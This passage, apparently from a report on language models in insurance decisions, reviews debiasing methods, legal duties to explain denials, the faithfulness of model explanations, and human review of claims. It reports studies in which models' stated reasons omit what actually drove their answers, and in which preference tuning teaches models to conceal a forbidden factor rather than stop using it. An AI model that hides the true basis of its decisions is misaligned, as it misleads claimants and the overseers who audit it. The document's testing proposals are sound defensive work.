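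Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this result holds in a more realistic setting. They gave models real résumés with changed names and tried four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version of the task, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates stayed under 2 percentage points for the four open models in their main comparison. They then added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

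The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed gaps, of 6 to 9 points, when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, which is still disparate treatment. Testing only for harm to minorities would miss it.

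These models are now old, but the experiment is directly relevant to insurance because real claim files contain a lot of context. A vendor might show that an instruction works on one-paragraph claims, and the insurer might then add its own guidelines, forty pages of policy wording and an order to refer only the most suspicious claims for investigation. That order resembles the top-10% rule, so the insurer should run the paired test with the complete production prompt.

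*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 mortgage lending experiment in which Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real loan records. They stated each applicant's race and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment never states the applicant's race, so it is closer to the case of the old house. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused in five states and gave two versions of each to four small open models. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group. The other substituted a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

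With no anti-bias instruction, Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often by an average of 12.0 points. In the worst case, Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 54.7% of applications, against 34.0% for the white versions. The instructions had erratic effects:

- Telling the model that neighbourhood must not influence the decision cut Llama's average gap to 5.6 points, but raised the gap for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 4.1 to 4.6.
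- A reminder to be fair and comply with lending law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8.
- Casting the model as a fair-lending examiner lowered Qwen's gap slightly, to 3.8, but raised Llama's to 14.1.

The instructions also affected the reasons for denial, which the models had to choose from nine official codes. The researchers made 60 comparisons across models, states and groups. Without an instruction, the models chose the vague code "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of them. With the reminder about lending law, they did so in 35. An insurer that checks only denial rates after editing a prompt would miss this change.

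Agarwal and colleagues tested small models, and their prompts contained no credit scores, so the neighbourhood may have carried more weight than it would in a full file. They also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on, which could have made the instructions less effective. More importantly, the prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a number. A home insurer has no reason to put that number in a file, and deleting it would be safer than asking the model to ignore it. The study doesn't show how much bias would remain if the model had only the street address.

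### Preference tuning for equal treatment

Two experiments from 2026 used preference tuning to make models treat people more equally, and both found side effects.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers worked with BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark that Boufaied and colleagues also used. A typical BBQ question asks which of two people fits a description, and it is ambiguous if the text doesn't contain the answer. The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 preference pairs, tuned each model on them, and then tested it for bias on nine characteristics.

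When the researchers pooled all the questions, results improved for most characteristics. On the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy fell significantly in all three models for physical appearance. It also fell for sexual orientation and disability, although the training had concerned only gender. Accuracy doesn't show which way the new errors went, since a model can fail an ambiguous question by choosing either person.

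The questions are very different from insurance decisions, but the side effect matters because insurance law protects many characteristics. Even if a vendor tunes a claims model on pairs of files that differ by race and the racial gap closes, the insurer would still need to rerun the paired tests for disability, religion and the other characteristics on Colorado's list.

In the other experiment, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, researchers at Meta used a reinforcement method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. *BiasGRPO* (2026) also recommends GRPO for reducing bias, arguing that DPO and the older reinforcement method both have serious trade-offs.

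GRPO also has a weakness, because it compares answers only within each prompt. Suppose the reward model scores three answers to a male customer at 6, 7 and 8, and three answers to a female customer at 1, 2 and 3. GRPO treats the two sets alike, so the training signal doesn't reflect that the woman received worse answers.

The Meta team also found bias in the reward model. It scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person, by about 0.24 on its own scale. GRPO cancels a constant difference like this, but not the small bonus the reward model also gave to answers written for the group named in the prompt. Training therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to race and gender, even when race and gender were irrelevant.

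The team started with a small model trained on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person, so that it began with little demographic bias. Ordinary GRPO made its answers more helpful but widened the gap between groups on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions. The team then tried four corrections. The best one takes the answers to two versions of a prompt, swaps words such as "he" and "she" so that it can score both sets under the same prompt, and equalises their average rewards. Open-ended answers became more even-handed, with little loss of helpfulness. The gap on the yes-or-no decisions still grew under every correction, though more slowly than under ordinary GRPO.

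The correction was weaker when training also included prompts for which race or gender did matter. The team applied it only to pairs of prompts where the difference was irrelevant, and the gap in decisions ended up as wide as under ordinary training. Insurance files contain both relevant and irrelevant personal details, and the same detail, such as a claimant's wheelchair, can be relevant in one case and irrelevant in another.

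A narrow test can also mislead. One correction trained the model to give similar probabilities to each next word under both versions of a prompt, and it did well on multiple-choice tests. But when a white person and a Black person asked the corrected model how to reach a long-term savings goal, it gave both of them general steps and sent only the Black person to Black-led institutions and church workshops. An insurer's customer assistant could similarly vary its advice about extra water cover and still pass a test made only of yes-or-no questions.

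### What further training can undo

An insurer may start with a model that its developer has tuned to avoid stereotypes and train it further on claim files. Several results suggest that the insurer can't assume the earlier tuning was complete, or that it will still work after the further training.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal verdicts than speakers of standard English. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable, but the bias against the dialect remained. A claims model may therefore do well on the name test and still treat an owner's account differently because of how the owner writes.

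Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model could weaken its safeguards against harmful requests even when the training examples were harmless. They studied refusals rather than equal treatment, so this is only indirect evidence about fairness, but it shows that training a model for one purpose can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change.

The mortgage study tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another team had fine-tuned for finance. Its average gap in denial rates was 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the general Llama model. But when it denied both versions of an application, it cited insufficient cash significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 8 of 15 comparisons, while the general model did so in none. In New York, it cited insufficient cash in 35% of these denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 18% for the other version, although the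 applicants' finances were identical. One pair of models can't establish that the financial training caused this disparity, but the results don't support the idea that training on industry data makes a model fairer.

None of these experiments tested whether a fairness improvement lasts after the model is tuned again for an unrelated task. In the Meta study, which comes closest, the gap kept growing as preference training continued, even with a correction in place. An insurer that tunes a "debiased" model on its own files needs to repeat the fairness tests afterwards, however good the vendor's results were.

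### Scoring the reasoning before the answer

The grader that Hall and colleagues trained gives each of a model's 32 chains of reasoning about a case a fairness score r between 0 and 1. The weight of a chain's vote is proportional to

e^(r/τ),

where τ sets how much fairness counts. In one criminal-justice case, a chain that treated the defendant's race as irrelevant scored 0.931, and one that used race as a risk factor scored 0.699. With τ = 0.2, the first chain's vote counts about 3.2 times as much as the second's. Eight chains like the first would therefore outvote 24 like the second. A very large τ would turn the method into a simple majority vote.

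They tested the method on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, flagging toxic comments and inferring occupations from biographies. The model making the decisions was small, with 3 billion weights. The gap between Black and white defendants in false positives (people labelled high-risk who did not reoffend) fell by 25% to 75%, with no loss of accuracy. This gap is the closest in these experiments to the difference in wrongful denials that the water-damage specification limits. In the toxic-comment task, gaps by religion and sexual orientation fell by up to 40%, but the gap for religion started above 60 points, so even a 40% cut would leave more than 36 points.

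A fairness instruction in the prompt also helped in some of these tasks, but it substantially reduced accuracy. A simple majority vote sometimes widened the gaps. The grader worked fairly well with a second model that had played no part in its training. That model's overall error gap for defendants narrowed, but one component of it, the gap in how often the model correctly identified people who reoffended, was wider than under majority voting.

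An insurer can use the method without access to the model's weights, provided that the supplier makes the reasoning available, but every claim requires 32 chains of reasoning. A more serious problem is that the grader can penalise only bias that appears in the text. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the name reversed the decision and found no mention of race or gender in the model's reasoning, so a grader would have had nothing to penalise. The same could happen with a claims model that recommends denial because of the claimant's surname but mentions only an old stain in its reasoning.

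### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks' own repair works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Lists for texts about Black people and texts about white people differ on average, and that difference defines a direction. The edit moves every list to the midpoint along this direction:

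v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v is the original list, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v · u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about one group average 4 along the direction and texts about the other average 2, then b is 3, and the edit moves every word to 3. The rest of the list stays the same. The researchers applied the edit at every word and every layer, for both race and gender.

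The researchers found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' hypothetical cases, then tested the edit on real résumés. In the realistic settings where instructions had failed, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. Scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, and average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points.

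These are the best results of the four methods, but they come from hiring decisions and cover only two racial groups and two genders. A company that rents access to a model usually can't edit its activations, so the method suits insurers or vendors that run open models on their own systems. The edit may also remove information the model needs, such as whether a blood count in a life insurance application belongs to a man or a woman. The researchers didn't test tasks where gender properly affects the answer. Water-damage claims would be a safer place to try the edit, because the claimant's gender shouldn't matter there.

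### How the four methods compare

The effect sizes in the table can't be used to rank the four methods, because no study here ran all four on the same files and the starting gaps ranged from under 1 point to over 60.

| Method | Effect on gaps between groups | Loss of accuracy | Transfer to new cases | After further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | From near-elimination to an increase | Substantial in Hall and colleagues' tests | Poor; gaps returned with realistic context | Not tested |
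| Preference tuning | Slowed growth of the gap; worse results for some untargeted characteristics | Little loss of helpfulness | Better on open-ended answers than on decisions | Gap grew as training continued |
| Scoring the reasoning | Cuts of 20% to 75% in most tests | Little or none | Worked on three tasks and, less evenly, a second model | Not tested |
| Internal edit | Usually to below 1 point | 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general exam | Good, within hiring | Not tested |

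An insurer can reapply an instruction, a grader or an internal edit after each round of tuning, because all three operate when the model runs. They may no longer work, though. For example, tuning can shift the model's activations, so the insurer would have to check the directions used in the internal edit and perhaps recompute them.

Waiting for better models may not be enough either. Larger models were generally fairer in the call-centre study, but *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal sentencing and found that neither size nor release date had a significant effect on fairness. In that study, more accurate predictions were associated with more bias.

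### Whether anyone tested a legal or actuarial standard

Most of these experiments test whether a model gives the same answer when only a signal of group membership changes. This test fits the ban on disparate treatment fairly well but covers only part of what insurance law requires. A few studies used other standards.

Hu and colleagues came closest to building the law into a paired test. They took cases from 1,100 court documents, removed those in which the law makes a detail such as the defendant's sex or occupation relevant, and then changed that detail in the remaining cases. A defendant's occupation can matter in a bribery case, so a different sentence there would not be evidence of bias. An insurer could sort its test files in the same way. A genetic test result may be relevant to a large German life policy but forbidden for a small one, so a change in output that is acceptable for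 the large policy would be a failure for the small one.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents on invented profiles with names that signal race and gender. It applies the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. This rule would be far too lenient for claims. If an insurer approved 95% of one group's covered claims and 80% of another's, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes, even though the second group's claims would be wrongly denied four times as often.

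*InsClaimBench* tests models against a contractual standard, with correct answers drawn from policy terms and insurance law, but it doesn't compare groups. Hall and colleagues compared groups against real outcomes outside insurance. The test a claims department needs would combine the two designs, using files with a known correct payment and several versions of each claimant, and counting wrongful denials by group.

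None of these experiments tested actuarial fairness, which would require files linked to expected costs. A researcher could create such files for several thousand invented applicants, using the earlier example of two territories, where the place itself accounts for $200 of the $320 difference in average claims. The model would rate each applicant's risk, and the researcher would convert the ratings into dollars. If ratings for applicants from the same group differed by $200 between the territories, they would reflect the risk of the place. If they differed by $320, they would also reflect which group the applicants' neighbours belong to.

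## Giving the applicant or claimant a true reason

In Karvonen and Marks' hiring experiment, the written reasoning left out the effect of candidates' names, so an employer who sent it to candidates could have misled them. An insurer that sends out a model's reasons runs the same risk, and it often has a legal duty to give reasons.

### What insurers must tell applicants

If the insurer refuses the buyer of the old house partly because of a credit report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to give the buyer a notice, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*. The insurer must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the buyer about the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, although a score built to predict insurance claims may fall outside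 the act's definition of a credit score. The act doesn't require the insurer to explain its own decision.

The duty applies even if the report was only part of the basis for the refusal. If a model's summary mentions a missed loan payment from the report and the underwriter takes it into account, the applicant should get a notice. An insurer can't tell which applicants to notify unless the summary shows where each statement came from.

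New York expects more in underwriting and pricing. Gaul and Potesky explain that the insurer must give specific reasons for an adverse decision and the specific source of the information behind it. It must also disclose whether it uses AI or data from outside vendors, and tell applicants that they can ask for the data that led to the decision. An insurer can't excuse a vague answer on the grounds that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. According to the law firm Foley (2024), the regulator holds that inadequate disclosure may be an unfair trade practice. For the life insurer's summariser, "your medical records" is probably too vague a source, and "your doctor's letter of 3 May" would be better.

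California has a similar rule for car insurance. An insurer that refuses a driver who qualifies as a "Good Driver" must set out all the facts behind the refusal. Section 2632.14.3 of the California Code of Regulations rejects "mere conclusory statements" without facts about that applicant, and a model can easily produce such statements.

### What insurers must tell claimants

Most states have adopted a model act on unfair claims practices, according to Claims Journal (2011). The act prohibits 14 practices, including failing to promptly give a "reasonable and accurate explanation" of the basis for a denial. A letter that gives the wrong reason is not accurate, even if the reason is plausible and the denial is correct. The act is aimed at flagrant violations and general business practices, not single lapses, but a model that drafts every denial letter can repeat one flaw often enough to make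 it a general practice within days.

California's claims regulation is more detailed. According to Ezel's *Coverage Position / Denial Response (Policyholder)*, a template letter for people disputing a denial, the insurer must accept or deny a claim within 40 days of receiving proof of it, and a written denial must list every basis for the decision and the policy provisions relied on.

Health insurers have similar duties. The Washington Administrative Code's *Notice and explanation of adverse benefit determination* requires them to give the specific reasons and policy sections behind an adverse decision in plain language, along with the review procedure. Members of some employer health plans can also get a free copy of any internal rule or guideline behind a denial, according to Boston University's *Notice of Claim Decision*. An instruction in a model's prompt to recommend denial for a second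 scan within a year could well count as an internal rule.

### European rights to an explanation

EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A decision that a human signs off may still fall under these rules, because the court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

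The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only high-risk uses, so it doesn't apply to the kitchen leak. It will probably have little practical effect until the rules for those uses start in December 2027.

### Reasons, attributions and records

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things, and a vendor may offer one when the law calls for another.

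The model's *written reasons* are text that it generates before or after its answer. They are easy to obtain and read, but the model generates them the same way as any other text, so they may not match what caused the answer.

An *attribution* divides the model's output among its inputs. Shapley values are one method New York suggests for finding what drives a disparity between groups, according to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024). Suppose the model recommends denial in 10% of runs when the file contains neither the old stain nor the plumber's note, 30% with only the stain, 50% with only the note, and 90% with both. Adding the stain raises the rate by 20 points if it is added before the note and by 40 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The note's value is 50, and together they account for the whole rise of 80 points.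 These values help an insurer investigate its model, but the owner can't learn from them whether the policy covers the leak.

A *record of the rule and facts* shows which clause the insurer applied and which facts it found to be true. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) offers a strict version of such a record.

 

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* prompts a language model to translate one section of a health policy into a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. The rule must be true exactly when a claim is covered, and it may use only a fixed list of claim facts. Ordinary software then applies the rule, so anyone can trace a denial to the condition that failed. The model may mistranslate the policy, but a lawyer can read the rule and correct it.

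US insurance law mainly requires this kind of record, because the insurer must give its own reasons rather than the model's. But the two sets of reasons are hard to separate when an adjuster follows the model's recommendation. If the model recommended denial because of the claimant's surname and the adjuster then found a policy clause to support it, the record would look in order, but the letter would still omit a cause of the denial.

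### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what influenced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't.

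Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

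*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the later study closest to underwriting. It tested seven models on invented loan applications, hiring files and university admissions files, changing one detail at a time. It looked for details that significantly shifted decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of loan applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

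Two small Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, also mostly without citing the tone. This result is a concern for insurers because claimants write their own accounts. The changes to the inputs may have introduced other signals, and the method finds only influences that a person or model proposes for testing. All seven models tested are now old.

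Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence on the other side. They tested whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer, in this case another model, to predict its answer on a similar case. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease and income, the gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident.

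So written reasons carry information about the model, but Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. This range is not an estimate of how many denial letters would be false. Still, a claimant needs the reason for their own denial to be true, and explanations that are informative on average don't guarantee that.

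Asking a model for better explanations can make them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text to change their own decision about it. One way of prompting them produced smaller edits that looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful. Luo and colleagues told a model to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. When the opinion still changed the answer, the model acknowledged it about 2% of the time, down from 23%.

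### Whether some groups get worse explanations

Two people who receive the same decision may get different explanations for it. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a signal of the person's group, usually the name. The prompt stated the decision and five models only had to explain it, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

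The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. Veldanda reports highly significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. Those tests are weak evidence of unequal treatment because they ignore the direction of each difference, and any two texts that aren't identical differ by more than zero. The study also has no baseline of pairs in which both names come from the same group.

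The results that show the direction of the difference are more useful. Explanations for Muslim applicants contained 1.55 fewer distinct reasons on average than those for Christian applicants. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for racial minorities did not differ significantly in length or number of reasons. The religious comparison uses only eight scenarios, and with 25 such comparisons, about one would look significant by chance.

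The choice of model affected the differences between explanations more than the instructions did. The average difference in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

None of the scenarios concerned insurance, but an insurer can easily run a better version of the test on its own denial letters. It should count the specific facts and clauses in each letter, because a claimant who gets two reasons instead of four has less to use in challenging the denial. It should also record the direction of every difference and include pairs with two names from the same group.

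### Why preference tuning rewards plausible reasons

An insurer might try to improve its letters by asking staff or customers which of two drafts they prefer, then tuning the model on their choices. The reward in this preference tuning, r(x, y), depends only on the file x and the draft y. If two models write the same letter about the same leak, citing mineral deposits on the pipe, they receive the same reward, even if one recommended denial because of the deposits and the other because of the claimant's district. No number of these preference labels can therefore train the second model to give its true reason.

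Training can make this worse. If the second model sometimes wrote, truthfully, that it gave weight to the district, labellers would rightly reject that draft, because the district is an improper reason. But the model could learn to satisfy them either by no longer using the district or by no longer mentioning it.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, observed this with a small Llama model. In one task, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes about the profession. The researchers generated 16 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Stereotyped answers rose from 57% to 72%, while explanations that acknowledged the profession's influence rose only from 23% to 30%. The researchers also tuned models with DPO on preferences from two reward models. In seven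 of eight comparisons, the tuned models relied more on the forbidden information but did not acknowledge it correspondingly more often.

Their remedy is to give the reward model both the text and the answer that the model gives without the forbidden information, so the reward model can penalise an explanation that conceals that information's influence. This reduced misleading explanations in both of their test tasks. Before anyone labels a letter, an insurer could similarly run each file with and without the surname and district, and set aside any file where the recommendation changes.

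### Two denial letters for the kitchen leak

A model tuned to write letters that readers like might produce this one:

> Thank you for your patience while we reviewed your claim. We understand how stressful water damage can be. We have concluded that the damage to your kitchen is consistent with long-term seepage, which your policy does not cover. You are welcome to contact us with any questions.

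The letter is polite and may be right, but it gives the owner nothing specific to dispute. The owner can't tell which clause the insurer applied, how long "long-term" is, what the evidence was, or whether anyone considered the loud bang on Tuesday night.

The second letter starts from the adjuster's record. The policy wording and the facts are invented.

> We are denying your claim of 14 January for water damage to your kitchen floor. Exclusion 7, on page 14 of your policy, reads: "We do not cover damage from water that leaks or seeps for more than 14 days." We found that the pipe under your sink had been leaking since about 2 December, six weeks before your claim. Your plumber's report of 15 January describes a corroded pinhole with thick mineral deposits around it, and rot in the floor below. The meter readings you sent us show that your overnight water use rose on 2 December and stayed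 high. You told us that you heard a loud bang on Tuesday 12 January, but the plumber found no other break in the pipes, so we do not think the bang caused this damage. We will look again if you send us photographs of the floor from before that night or another plumber's opinion. You can also write to the address above to ask for a review by an adjuster who has not worked on your claim, or complain to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner. We will send you a copy of any document we mention here if you ask.

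The owner can now check the meter readings, point out that a houseguest arrived on 2 December, or find a plumber who disagrees about the deposits. If the insurer is wrong, this letter makes the mistake much easier to find.

A language model can still draft most of the second letter, provided that it doesn't supply the reasons.

| Part of the letter | Where it comes from | Check before sending |
|---|---|---|
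| Policy clause | The policy in force on the date of the loss | Software compares the quotation with the policy, word for word |
| Finding of fact | The adjuster's entry in the claim record | The adjuster confirms the date and the wording |
| Evidence | Documents in the file | The adjuster opens each cited page |
| Evidence for the claimant | The owner's account and anything that supports it | The adjuster confirms that the letter answers it |
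| Review and complaint routes | Fixed text for each state | The legal team updates it when the rules change |

A refusal in New York underwriting would also need the disclosures about AI and outside data.

### Removing the stated reason

The second letter gives a reason that the owner can verify, but it doesn't prove that this reason drove the model's recommendation. The insurer can test that on a sample of denied claims:

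1. Copy the file and change the evidence for the stated reason. For the leak, the plumber now describes a fresh split in a clean pipe, the floor has no rot, and the meter readings rise only on 12 January. Replacing the evidence is better than deleting it, because a gap in the file might itself affect the answer.
2. Make another copy that changes only the invoice number, as in the paired test.
3. Run all three files 20 times each, with the full production prompt. Asking for an explanation can influence the decision, so the request for one has to stay in if the live system includes it.
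4. Compare the recommendations. If denials fall from 19 of 20 to 2 of 20 with the changed evidence, and stay at 19 with the new invoice number, the stated reason mattered. If they fall only to 18, the letter may be giving a reason that made little difference.
5. Restore the evidence and remove details that the letter doesn't mention, such as the surname, the district and earlier claims. If the recommendation changes now, the letter is incomplete.

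Luo and colleagues turned the last step into a way to repair the answer. Their software removes whatever the model's explanation didn't credit, asks the model again, and uses the new answer. In tests with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions about people, the gains were smaller and less certain.

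An insurer shouldn't apply this repair to a whole claim file. If the first draft left out the loud bang, the software would delete it from the file, and the model would decide again without the owner's best evidence. Removing only details that should never matter, such as the surname, avoids this problem.

The check can also mislead when two reasons are each sufficient. If the deposits and the meter readings would each lead to denial on their own, changing only one of them doesn't change the decision, even though both are genuine reasons. The tester has to change them separately and then together.

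Passing the check also doesn't rule out discrimination. Suppose that, with the deposits in the file, the model recommends denial in 95% of runs for one surname and 60% for another, and that without them the rate is 5% for both. The stated reason passes for both claimants, even though changing the surname shifts the denial rate by 35 percentage points. Only a paired test would reveal that difference. The check also can't establish whether the reason is correct, since a model that misreads 2 January as 2 December will rely on the wrong date consistently.

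Finally, the check applies to the model's recommendation, while the letter gives the insurer's decision. An adjuster can't decide the same claim 20 times with a fresh mind, so the insurer can give the original file to some adjusters and the changed file to others, with and without the model's recommendation, and compare their decisions. If the adjusters deny the claim whenever the model recommends denial, whatever the plumber found, the recommendation is the true reason for the denial.

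## Human review of claims decisions and the lawsuits over it

If adjusters deny every claim that the model recommends denying, a person signs each decision but does very little review. Imsirovic told US regulators that insurers most often answer questions about AI governance by saying that a human is in the loop, so it matters what that person can see and do. The evidence comes from experiments, mostly in medicine, on how people use automated advice, and from three lawsuits over systems that screen or review claims.

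### What a reviewer needs

An adjuster who reads only the model's summary of the kitchen leak can't tell that it leaves out the loud bang, even if they can check that the recommendation follows from the summary. The reviewer therefore needs the original file, and the review screen should open on it, with the model's output to one side or hidden until later.

It is easy to measure whether reviewers have enough time. If a contested water claim takes 20 minutes to read properly, an adjuster with six hours a day for reviews can finish 18. If the logs show 60 approvals a day, each claim got six minutes on average, and the adjuster can't have read most of the files properly. A manager who sets a target of 60 a day makes this nearly unavoidable.

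The reviewer also needs the authority to pay a claim against the model's recommendation, without a supervisor's permission or damage to a performance score. If the software requires a written reason for disagreeing but only one click for agreeing, agreeing is easier for a busy reviewer. It is better to require one sentence either way, naming the page that the decision was based on.

The company should record the model's recommendation, the model version, the adjuster's decision and reason, and any later reversal. Without these records, it can't show a regulator, or confirm for itself, that a person ever changed the result.

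### How often people follow wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers handled wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

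Showing the reviewer an explanation of a model's advice may not help much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians short patient cases with X-rays. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

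Advice from a language model seems to have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with training in AI worked through six cases. Those given advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, while those given error-free advice scored about 85%.

Following automated advice is often sensible, though. Kate Goddard and colleagues tested 26 British family doctors on prescribing decisions. After seeing automated advice, the doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1%. People can also resist bad advice when they have other information. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose software sometimes displayed wrong risk scores because of a fault. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, though nobody had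 told them about the fault.

The biggest fairness worry is that reviewers may follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 participants and found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow a negative assessment when it concerned a member of an ethnic minority. A later experiment with civil servants did not reproduce this result.

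None of these experiments involved insurance adjusters. Adjusters might do better than the participants, because an adjuster who doubts a recommendation can open the plumber's note, which is easier than reinterpreting a mammogram. But adjusters handle far more cases and are probably more tired.

### State Farm and the claims that took longer

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 after a dispute over hail damage, and a second homeowner later joined the suit. The complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm* alleges that the company screens claims for possible fraud with machine-learning tools that subject Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny more often. The plaintiffs argue disparate impact under the federal Fair Housing Act, so they don't have to prove that State Farm meant to discriminate. Their main evidence is a survey of about 800 State Farm customers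 in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners reported more delays and more requests for paperwork than white homeowners.

In September 2023 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed part of the case but let one claim under the act continue. At that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. State Farm denies discriminating, and argued that the plaintiffs had not connected any particular practice to the difference. The ruling did not establish which tools State Farm used or whether they caused the delays. The survey can't settle this either, because it depends on customers' memories and doesn't compare claims for the same damage. (The ruling is now three years old, so anyone who relies on the case should check the docket for later decisions.)

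Human review is itself part of the alleged harm here. A claim that passes the screen gets paid quickly, while one that fails goes to a person who asks for more receipts. An insurer can have people review claims and still treat claimants unequally if software chooses whose claims they review.

### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing stay

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide federal health benefits, mostly to older people. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and a company it later bought, naviHealth, used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage of post-hospital care.

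UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates, from similar patients, how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve coverage but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who decide individually and, according to the company, without relying on nH Predict.

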